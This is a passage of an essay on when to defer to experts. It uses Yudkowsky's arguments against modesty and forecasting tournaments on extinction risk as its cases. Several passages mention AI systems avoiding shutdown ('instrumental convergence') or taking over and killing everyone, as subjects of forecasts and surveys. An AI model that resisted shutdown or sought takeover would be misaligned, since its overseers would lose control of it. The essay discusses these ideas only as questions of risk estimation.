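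This shows only that the bank's expertise gave weak grounds for thinking it was right, not that it was wrong. A moderate amount of ordinary evidence could therefore settle the matter. Yudkowsky's evidence came from economics bloggers such as Scott Sumner. He had seen some of them make correct predictions, and their criticism of the bank made sense to him. Less than a month after his exchange with John, the bank set out to double the money supply under a new governor. Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3%, after a period of falling output.

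One reader doubted that the earlier policy had been so bad. Between 1992 and 2007, output per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year in Japan, compared with 2.0% in the United States, and Japanese unemployment had never risen above 5.6%. The growth after the policy changed is also weak evidence, because nobody knows what would have happened without the change.

Another reader raised an objection more important to the dispute about modesty, which was that a modest observer would have reached the same answer as Yudkowsky. Sumner was an economist with a good record, and Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank, so the observer could have sided with them without understanding any of the economics. A real test would be a case in which Yudkowsky disagreed with the bank based only on his own understanding of economics, and was right. The reader expected that he would usually be wrong, since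 even a bank with poor incentives probably faces some pressure to be accurate.

Yudkowsky's other example comes closer to such a test. His wife had severe seasonal depression. A small light box hadn't helped her, but winter sunshine in Chile had. He could find no study of much brighter indoor light, and he didn't count this against the idea, because he thought medical researchers might well have left it untested. He spent about $600 to hang 130 LED bulbs in their home. Her symptoms mostly went away in one winter, and partly in the next, when she had fewer lights. This is one patient, with no comparison group. But he could justify the experiment without believing it would probably work, as long as he thought finding out was worth $600.

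Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that estimates of extinction risk should be easy to get wrong, because nobody makes money by correcting them and a trader who bet on extinction and won could never collect. A consensus of 0.5% could stay wrong for decades, but it could be too high as easily as too low. A forecaster who believes the risk is 20% won't be rewarded for being right either, so the lack of incentives is a reason to give the consensus less weight but not to give her own estimate more.

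Two other readers' stories support opposite conclusions. A former derivatives trader recalled noticing early in his career that the market was underpricing some new kinds of currency option. His managers asked why all the other banks, some of them much larger, should be wrong. After about a year he managed to buy the options, and he made a lot of money. In his experience, such mistakes last longest in new products whose market is growing fast, which suggests that a young field like existential risk might contain many of them. The second reader described a plan to buy the latest iPhone on its release day and resell it in Argentina, and explained that few others did so because they couldn't speak Spanish well enough or wouldn't queue at three in the morning. An Argentinian replied that import duties, taxes and fees probably eliminated the profit. People can easily think of reasons why they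 are unusually well placed, and their plans can fail even when those reasons are true.

### Using everything one knows about oneself

Suppose the forecaster says that she has studied the common errors in judging probabilities and practised avoiding them. A modest critic might reply that any crank would say something similar. Yudkowsky thinks that this reply throws evidence away. Probability theory requires a reasoner to use all the evidence she has, so she should estimate

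P(she is accurate | she has studied and practised these methods),

rather than

P(she is accurate | she thinks that her method is good).

He formulates the rule that he thinks lies behind the critic's reply and calls it Rule M, for modesty. The rule applies to a broad class of people, such as everyone who believes that their way of forming beliefs is better than average. Some of them trust the Bible, some trust the words of Muhammad, and some trust Bayes's rule. The class has an average level of fallibility, F, and most members are sure that they are less fallible than the rest. Under Rule M, each member must estimate their own fallibility as F and may not ask how fallible the people in their own narrower group are.

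Yudkowsky applies the rule to sleep. People who are dreaming usually don't think that they are. If a third of the moments when people don't think they are dreaming occur in dreams, then under Rule M there is a 33% chance you are asleep now. He finds this absurd, because a person who is awake has evidence that a dreamer lacks, whether or not dreamers can reason properly about it. To use invented numbers, if 95% of people who are awake but only 10% of dreamers would have the experience of reading a line of print twice and finding it unchanged, then having just done so raises the chance that you are awake from 67% to 95%.

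Yudkowsky adds two further arguments meant to show that the rule leads to absurdity. In the first, someone had suggested to him that we should think of every brain as a box that sends out opinions, and not assume that our own box is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why, in that case, the man didn't believe in God, as most of the boxes do. The man answered, "Just no." But if the man may overrule the majority about God, he is using his own judgement about when to defer, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

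The other example is an artificial mind far more intelligent than any human. Many psychiatric patients have believed that they were vastly more intelligent than other people, and all of them were wrong. They would also reject being compared with the other patients. Under Rule M, the machine should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital, even though it remembers the engineers who built it.

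The argument about God counts against Finney's proposal to follow the average opinion of humanity, but it doesn't apply in the same way to Lewis, who weights people by reliability and puts the probability that God exists at about 0.1. He discounts the large number of believers because most of them didn't reach their belief independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, because religious people are more likely to choose that subject. He doesn't go much lower than 0.1 because some very able thinkers are religious.

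But the second step of Yudkowsky's argument does apply to Lewis. If Lewis may decide that scientists count for more than believers in general, a believer may decide that priests are the real experts. Lewis concedes that modesty needs some initial judgements about who is reliable. He also admits that working out which group a question belongs to, and how independent its members are, begins to look like inside-view reasoning. His version of modesty therefore doesn't oblige him to believe in God, but it does rely on his own judgement to choose the experts.

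The machine's case is easier for Lewis, because he wants people to believe what a well-informed outsider would. An outsider who had read the machine's construction records and watched it solve problems beyond any human would soon stop comparing it with a patient. Lewis's warning that most cranks have a story about why the mainstream ignores them does resemble Rule M. He thinks anyone with such a story has reason to worry. That seems a fair place to start, as long as the person can then point to facts that distinguish her from the cranks.

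Some facts are much better evidence than others that a person is right to reject an expert consensus. Suppose that one in twenty people who reject a consensus turns out to be right. If 90% of those who are right can explain why the experts are biased, and so can 90% of those who are wrong, then having such an explanation leaves a dissenter's chance of being right at 5%. If half of those who are right persuade several experts, but only one in twenty of those who are wrong do, then a dissenter who has persuaded several experts has about a 34% chance of being right. These invented figures illustrate how someone can follow Yudkowsky's advice to use all their evidence and still get little support from most of the things that make them feel confident.

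Yudkowsky is not very worried about cranks. He cites Flon's law, a programmers' saying that nobody will ever invent a language in which it is hard to write bad code. He argues that any advice about thinking can likewise be misused, and that trying to make it crank-proof won't produce good advice. This may be right about designing rules for other people, but it is less helpful to a forecaster who suspects that she may be a crank.

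He does defer to some people, and he describes how he came to defer to his colleague Anna Salamon. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning time or money already spent that can't be recovered. She suggested finding volunteers and improvising a session. He preferred to write a careful script, which failed after two months of work. He was impressed that Salamon had heard and understood his reasons and had still disagreed. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of two people was thinking more clearly, and he now hesitates to disagree with her. He also points out that an outsider would have backed him because he had the more impressive public record at the time, so reputation can mislead. But the case also fits the symmetry argument quite well, since the two were roughly peers and he would have done better by moving towards her view.

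### Tests for claiming to beat the experts

Someone can show that a group of experts is biased and still be less accurate than the group. Lewis therefore asks anyone who dismisses expert opinion, "How are you better?" Political ideology may distort economics, for example, but amateurs also have ideologies and know less economics. Drug companies want favourable results, but these are easier to get when a drug works, so even their studies provide some evidence.

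He also warns against arguments that seem to settle a question immediately. A student in a first economics course may conclude that a minimum wage must hurt low-paid workers, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. In one poll, 38 American economists were fairly evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage would harm low-skilled employment. They had all surely seen the student's argument, so it is more likely that they know something the student doesn't than that they overlooked it.

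Suppose the forecaster who believes 20% rejects the panel's 0.5% because she thinks its members are afraid of sounding alarmist. She could apply such tests by asking herself the following questions, most of which come from Lewis.

1. Would anyone have gained by correcting the experts' error? Nobody would, so the error she suspects could have lasted. Someone who thinks that 0.5% is much too high can say the same.
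2. Do I have the same fault, or the opposite one? She isn't afraid of sounding alarmist, but she has given a year to the subject and might not enjoy finding out that the risk is tiny.
3. How large is the fault, and what advantages do the experts keep? If fear of ridicule makes the panellists divide their true estimates by three, the corrected figure is 1.5%. They also have good forecasting records, and she may not.
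4. Is there another group that lacks this fault and knows as much as I do? If other people who have worked on extinction for years and don't mind alarming anyone mostly say 3%, she has to explain why she disagrees with them as well.
5. Do the experts already know my argument? If they have read it and still believe 0.5%, she can't put the difference down to their ignorance.
6. If they don't know it, do they change their minds when they hear it?
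7. How often have I been right in earlier disagreements of this kind?

A forecaster can fail most of these tests and still be right to doubt the panel. If she has good evidence that its members report lower numbers than they believe, she should correct for that. But the correction might raise the panel's estimate from 0.5% to only 1% or 2%, and she needs some other reason to go to 20%. The same tests apply to someone who rejects high estimates because worried people choose to work on existential risk. He should say how much that raises the estimates.

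The sixth question can be tested with an experiment. Lewis reports Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's work. If the expert moves significantly towards the contrarian's view, the sceptic pays the fee, and otherwise the contrarian does. One critic of Yudkowsky thinks something similar has already happened. In the comments on *Inadequacy and Modesty*, this critic recalls that the philosopher David Chalmers once sent Yudkowsky's paper on decision theory to half a dozen leading specialists, none of whom was impressed.

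Defenders of Yudkowsky answer that later papers present the theory better, and that new ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another. That seems true, but it only weakens the test. Experts' failure to be persuaded by an argument is weak evidence against it after six months, but considerably stronger evidence after twenty years of discussion.

### Contrarians' track records

Lewis doubts that anybody can reliably tell when to overrule the experts. He compares the most successful contrarians he knows of to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict but still mostly fail. He adds the philosopher William MacAskill's point that if you pick out the contrarians with the best records, many will just have been lucky. So when a good contrarian attacks a consensus, Lewis thinks you should become less sure of the consensus but shouldn't adopt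 the contrarian's view. He thinks the contrarian should do the same, while continuing to look for evidence.

This advice can change an estimate greatly when the probabilities are small. Suppose a contrarian puts the risk of extinction at 20%, the consensus is 0.5%, and people with his record are right 30% of the time. If one of the two figures must be correct, a listener should put the risk at 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.5%, or about 6.4%. That is nearly thirteen times the consensus, even though she thinks he is probably wrong.

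A contrarian's record therefore matters, and people disagree sharply about Yudkowsky's. After Lewis posted his essay, one of Yudkowsky's defenders wrote that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record and that this was evidence against modesty. Lewis thought their record supported modesty. He credited them with one big success, taking AI seriously early, and saw little else. The book's main examples were a dispute in which Yudkowsky had relied on a recognised economist and a treatment he had tried on one person. Yudkowsky also admits some failures in the book. He had endorsed the writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, and he had lost a bet to John, who expected AI to improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky did.

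Carl Shulman took a position between Lewis's and Yudkowsky's. He thought that Yudkowsky had had some striking successes but tended to overestimate how often institutions go wrong, and should check more carefully for good reasons behind what they do. In Shulman's view, Yudkowsky had checked properly before defending the "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, but not before taking up unusual views on nutrition. Shulman himself reads the experts who disagree with him to find out whether they claim to know something he doesn't. On quantum mechanics, he found that their arguments were public, and that some supposed rivals of many-worlds leave open whether it is true. A forecaster could investigate a low estimate of extinction risk in the same way, by asking whether its supporters have considered her scenario and rejected it or never considered it.

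Disputes about God or quantum mechanics are a poor test of anyone's record, because nobody expects a decisive result soon. Lewis acknowledged that specialists would dismiss Yudkowsky's arguments in much the same way whether the mistake was theirs or his. Predictions about technology are a better test, because some specify dates.

### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

In 2022, Yudkowsky began to say publicly that misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what its makers want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, replied that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky on this. He thought Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

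Garfinkel listed several of Yudkowsky's forecasts as dramatic and overconfident. The table shows the main ones and how they look in October 2026.

| Forecast | When he made it | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, able to build things atom by atom, will arrive no later than 2010 and by default lead to extinction | By 1999, aged about 20 | Wrong. Nothing of the kind had arrived by 2010 |
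| His own small team will build an AI that surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong. The team never built one |
| A few programmers with little computing power will have a key insight and create an AI that rewrites itself and suddenly transforms the world | 2008 | Doing badly on computing power and team size. The sudden change hasn't happened but still could |
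| AI will probably kill everyone | About 50% in the early 2010s, near certainty by 2022 | Undecided |

The 2008 forecast comes from a long debate with Robin Hanson, who thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel noted in 2022 that both had been central to progress in AI, and they still are. The leading systems come from large companies with enormous data centres, not from what Yudkowsky called "a brain in a box in a basement". But AI companies now use their own systems to write software and help with research. The idea that AI could speed up its own development looks more plausible than it did in 2008, though the process has so far taken years and a great deal of hardware. Hanson didn't foresee all this either. Garfinkel notes that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that later looked like a dead end.

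The list is limited as evidence. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, and that a fuller survey would give a better impression. Yudkowsky was also very young when he made the first forecast, and some readers compared it to a foolish school essay. Garfinkel later rejected the comparison, because few young people decide that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it and work there for years. The forecast also resembles the one Yudkowsky was making in 2022. But Garfinkel agreed that he hadn't shown how to weigh such failures against Yudkowsky's long experience, and said he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or left it out. He was also willing to drop another example, an argument by Yudkowsky about how rational agents behave, after commenters suggested a more favourable reading.

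The main reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who commented on Garfinkel's post that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most other people's records look cleaner only because they never made large claims, partly because they hadn't had the ideas. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought that deference is mostly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding those. He gave more weight to the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade than to anything on Garfinkel's list. This is a version of the sixth test, though some of those people may have moved because they admired Yudkowsky rather than because of the arguments. Another commenter thought that almost nobody had been a better guide to the risks of AI than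 Yudkowsky from about 2004 to 2014, but advised readers to move towards his probabilities without adopting them.

Garfinkel answered that a person can have excellent ideas but unreliable probability estimates. The first person to take a theory seriously may have been first only because he was too confident when there was little evidence, so he isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Garfinkel also thought the movement had already decided to take AI seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

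Ngo doubted that this mattered much, because halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely change which projects deserve money. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. That rises to one in 20 if the probability is 95%, and to 19 in 20 if it is 5%. A funder dividing money between AI and pandemics therefore needs an estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone, as well as the reasons it might.

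Ngo also warned that records like the one Garfinkel compiled will favour people who say little. Such records will also favour people who move their estimates towards everyone else's before publishing them, because those estimates are less likely to look extreme. Readers who defer to the people with the best records may therefore be relying on people who deferred to others. This is a good reason to ask what kind of estimate someone was giving before marking it wrong. The kind of estimate is a weaker excuse for Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and the 2001 project, because he planned years of his own work around them.

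## Who counts as an expert on existential risk

A forecaster who moves her estimate towards the experts' still has to decide who the experts are. The candidates include people with excellent records on short-term forecasting questions, specialists in viruses or nuclear weapons, people who build AI systems, and people who have spent years studying how humanity might end. These groups give different estimates, and choosing one over another can change her answer tenfold.

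A consensus deserves a lot of deference when the people who share it meet four conditions:

1. Events have often shown them, fairly soon, which of their past judgements were wrong.
2. They know things that bear on this question, and not only on neighbouring ones.
3. They reached their views independently, so each of them adds some evidence.
4. They didn't join the group, or stay in it, because of the answer they already favoured.

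A long track record can make up for failing the other conditions. Many weather forecasters rely on the same computer models, so they aren't very independent, but this hardly matters because their record shows how accurate they are. Nobody has such a record on existential risk, a field that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes as having "slow accuracy feedback". The other three conditions therefore matter more there.

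### Superforecasters and subject experts

Superforecasters are people with top records in short-term forecasting tournaments, which ask questions such as who will win a foreign election or what gold will cost in a year. They have had more feedback on their forecasts than almost anyone else who forecasts world events, and nobody picked them for their opinions about extinction.

Superforecasters get their feedback from tournament questions, though, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that these are clear-cut in a way that real problems usually aren't. It also notes that superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group who volunteered because forecasting interested them. They may know little about engineered viruses or AI when they start. They also share a method, which often begins with how frequently similar things have happened before, so they may make similar errors about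 something that has never happened.

Subject experts know far more about part of the question. A virologist can say how a virus spreads, and experiments have corrected many of her beliefs about that. But whether a virus could kill everyone also depends on how governments react, how long remote islands could cut themselves off, and whether the survivors could rebuild. She has had no feedback on her judgement of the whole question. The fourth condition is also a problem for her, though less of one than for people who study extinction itself. People who think pandemics are a grave danger are more likely to specialise in them, but many virologists chose the field out of interest in viruses.

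### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, brought 80 superforecasters and 89 experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It had four stages:

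1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined online teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the two kinds of team, and the members argued and revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams, and its members could make final changes.

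The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, because few people would try harder for a small payment they wouldn't live to collect. For those questions, they asked for each person's own belief without offering a reward, and then paid people for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say.

Karger and his colleagues had tested this kind of payment on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third received no reward, a third were rewarded for accuracy, and a third were rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the unrewarded group. The tournament's main results nevertheless come from the unrewarded answers. Teammates also voted on whose explanations were most useful, and the winners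 received cash prizes.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For risks from a single cause, "experts" means specialists in that cause.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 2% | 12% |
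| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |

The two groups' forecasts differ by a factor of about two on catastrophe in general and about eight on extinction from AI. These differences can change the answers to practical questions. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers of new technology, and his results depend heavily on whose forecasts he uses.

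The tournament's experts were an unrepresentative sample. About 500 people applied, many after hearing of it through the organisers' contacts, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. A commenter on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's post about the results, quotes its finding that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated existential risk as a priority. Another commenter suggested that experts who agree to spend months forecasting existential risk are probably unusually open to strange ideas.

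Selection could also have worked the other way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters had refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they would rather spend the time reducing the risks. Nobody can correct for these effects because their size is unknown. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians, since both medians could be too high or both too low.

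A forecaster who defers only to people with good records still has to choose among them. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a reader compares the tournament with Samotsvety, a forecasting team that has done very well in public contests. Thirteen of its members put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe comes first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill anyone, but the gap seems too large for that difference to explain fully.

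### How little the debate changed

In the first stage, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The difference had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. If the two groups had treated each other as peers and averaged their estimates, as Lewis recommends, both would have finished near 3%. The experts did finish there, but the superforecasters moved slightly further away.

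The fall in the experts' median may not be due to persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final median comes from a slightly different group than the first. Karger also mentions the news at the time, which may have reassured some experts that people were taking AI safety more seriously. He saw little movement on most other questions.

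Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about the future. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, and do so more freely when no result will ever embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

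The second finding suggests poor judgement about other people. The first is harder to interpret, since someone who believes that AI will become dangerous late and suddenly would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters were just as hard to persuade.

A simpler explanation is that the debate was often bad. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought that some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. Sometimes an expert would say that his forecast came from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was only one philosopher's opinion. That objection was reasonable, since an expert who has merely adopted Ord's figure adds no evidence for it.

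Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled that he waited more than a week for replies, had forgotten the details by the time they came, and felt no connection with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another said he had often changed his mind in conversation but perhaps never in a comment thread.

The institute then tried a longer debate about AI alone, which it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it. For about eight weeks they read, wrote to each other and met on video calls, sometimes with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 30. The sceptics put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.1% and the concerned group at about 25%, and neither group changed its estimate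 much. Since the organisers had chosen people for their opinions, these figures can't show what experts in general believe, but they suggest that the disagreement remains after each side has heard the other's case at length.

The participants also said how they would change their estimates if various things happened by 2030. Learning the answer to the most informative question would be expected to narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at almost all economically important thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century therefore seems to be about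 timing.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than members of the public. Leaving the public aside, the most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

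Neither group forecast more accurately than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which supports averaging, but even the median was no more accurate than predicting that the trend would continue.

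Both groups did badly on AI. The table shows the probability they gave to results that AI systems in fact achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
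| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came about largely because language models improved faster than people expected. Together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single result, and so favour the experts by perhaps three or four to one.

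The experts may have done better on AI because they generally expect rapid technological change, rather than because they understood AI. They also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

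AI specialists have not always done better in other forecasting contests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, and they guessed too low. They did so again in a follow-up for 2023, when experts underestimated progress by even more. The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun to survey a regular panel of experts about AI. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggested the panel's median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Experts have therefore kept underestimating progress after several years of surprises, even though feedback on benchmarks arrives within months.

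In the tournament, the two groups of experts were equally accurate, so a forecaster cannot use their track records to choose between their conflicting estimates. The institute also found that the correlations between individual participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A forecaster who deferred to the most accurate participants would therefore get much the same answer as one who ignored accuracy.

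The short-run questions may have been a poor test of which view was more accurate. Karger noticed before the results came in that people who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the next few years. Suppose, for illustration, that worried forecasters give a 30% chance to some advance in AI by 2024 and unworried ones give it 25%. If the advance happens, someone who thought the two groups equally credible should raise their confidence in the worried group only from 50% to about 55%. Karger compares this to watching the start of a curve, where exponential growth still looks almost flat. With so few questions answered, a weak link between accuracy and views about extinction could also have gone unnoticed.

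The organisers hoped that skill at predicting other participants' forecasts might be an early sign of good long-range judgement. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the people who were best at this gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. That is some evidence for the lower estimates, but people who think like the crowd also score well on this measure. Superforecasters also have their own forum, so they had practice guessing what other superforecasters would say.

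More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, that result alone will favour the experts by nine to one, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one.

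Even so, it would be better evidence of when such AI arrives than of whether that AI kills everyone. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction from AI when they were asked to assume that general AI arrives by 2070. Four or five times their 0.38% is still under 2%, compared with the experts' 3%. Surprise at the speed of AI progress is a good reason for superforecasters to raise their estimates, but by their own reasoning, not all the way to the experts'.

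### AI researchers at large

If the tournament's experts were too few and too unusual, the forecaster might turn to AI researchers in general. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them several times. For its 2023 survey, described in Katja Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it wrote to people who had published at leading conferences. Karger admires this approach because, unlike his own tournament, it starts from a clearly defined group. About 40% of those who answered put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. The median answer was therefore at most 10%, but that 40% thought AI considerably more dangerous than the median superforecaster did.

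These researchers know how AI systems work and see their experiments fail every week. But building an AI system doesn't teach anyone how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and many researchers have never studied the arguments about extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals and graduate students how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. One of the safety ideas was "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Some 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

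Respondents who knew more about AI safety tended to worry more. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe.

Field suggests that some researchers are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. If so, the forecaster should give more weight to researchers who do, and her estimate should go up. Alternatively, people who already worry about AI may read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the worry silly don't. In that case, familiarity with the terms is a sign of interest, and it would correlate with worry even if the arguments were worthless.

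Several details of the survey make it hard to put much weight on the first interpretation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that people overstate the risk was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who trusted the off switch were roughly four people. Around a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the terms and worry about the risk, so they alone could have produced part of the correlation. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and he acknowledges that those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

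In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, including a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Reading about the danger hardly changed anyone's opinions. One might expect a larger effect if ignorance were the main reason for respondents' lack of concern, though people learn little about a subject from a few minutes of reading.

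The most worried respondents can also be accused of ignorance, because they knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could say that they fear AI because they have too little experience building it. To separate the effect of knowledge from self-selection, someone would have to pay a random sample of researchers to study the arguments on both sides for weeks, and then see how their views changed.

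### People who work on existential risk

A few hundred people specialize in existential risk itself. They have the most relevant knowledge, because they are the only group whose job is to think about the whole chain of events from an accident or a war to the death of the last survivors. Ord is the best known of them. In *The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war.

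Specialists in existential risk do worst on the fourth condition. Imagine that a thousand students look into existential risk, and 100 conclude that it is large while 900 conclude that it is small. Half of those who think it is large make it their career, because few things could matter more. Only one in fifty of the others does, since most people don't want to spend their lives on a problem they consider minor. The field then consists of 50 people who think the risk is large and 18 who think it is small. A survey would find that 74% of specialists think the risk is large, though only 10% of the students who looked into it reached that conclusion.

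Doctors also choose their specialities partly because they think certain diseases are serious, and we still trust them. But they see whether their patients recover or die, and a doctor who kept diagnosing cancer in healthy people would soon be corrected. This kind of selection does more harm in fields without such feedback.

The specialists are also not very independent, since they have read each other's work and many of them belong to the same movement. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI risk usually gave high ones for pandemics and nuclear war as well. Karger suggests that the risks could really be connected, for instance because AI makes it easier to design a virus, or that these people could have a general sense that civilisation is fragile. If the second explanation is right, someone's estimate for AI partly reflects their temperament, and we should treat it less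 as a product of special knowledge about AI.

The forecaster can partly avoid the selection problem by looking for people who studied the arguments for reasons unrelated to their views on the risk. The tournament's superforecasters come fairly close, since most hadn't chosen existential risk as a subject and they had money to gain from thinking about it carefully. After four months they still gave low estimates, which counts against the specialists' figures, though not heavily, given the quality of the debate. The sceptics who spent 80 hours in the later project are weaker evidence, because the organisers had invited them for their scepticism.

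### When a whole field leans one way

Selection tends to push the estimates of existential-risk specialists up, but other pressures can push a field's estimates down. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared climate scientists' projections with later observations, and argued that the scientists had erred "on the side of least drama". Several changes, including sea-level rise, had been faster than the main international assessments projected. The researchers argued that scientists demand more evidence for a frightening claim than for a reassuring one because they value restraint and don't want to look like alarmists.

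An assessment can lean this way even if none of its authors does. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments, published a range for the rise in sea level by the end of the century. The range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the panel thought nobody understood the process well enough to put a number on it. The panel explained this in the text, but readers who looked only at the range missed one of the main ways the rise could be larger. A panel on extinction that published only what all its members could agree on might leave out the most dangerous scenarios for the same reason.

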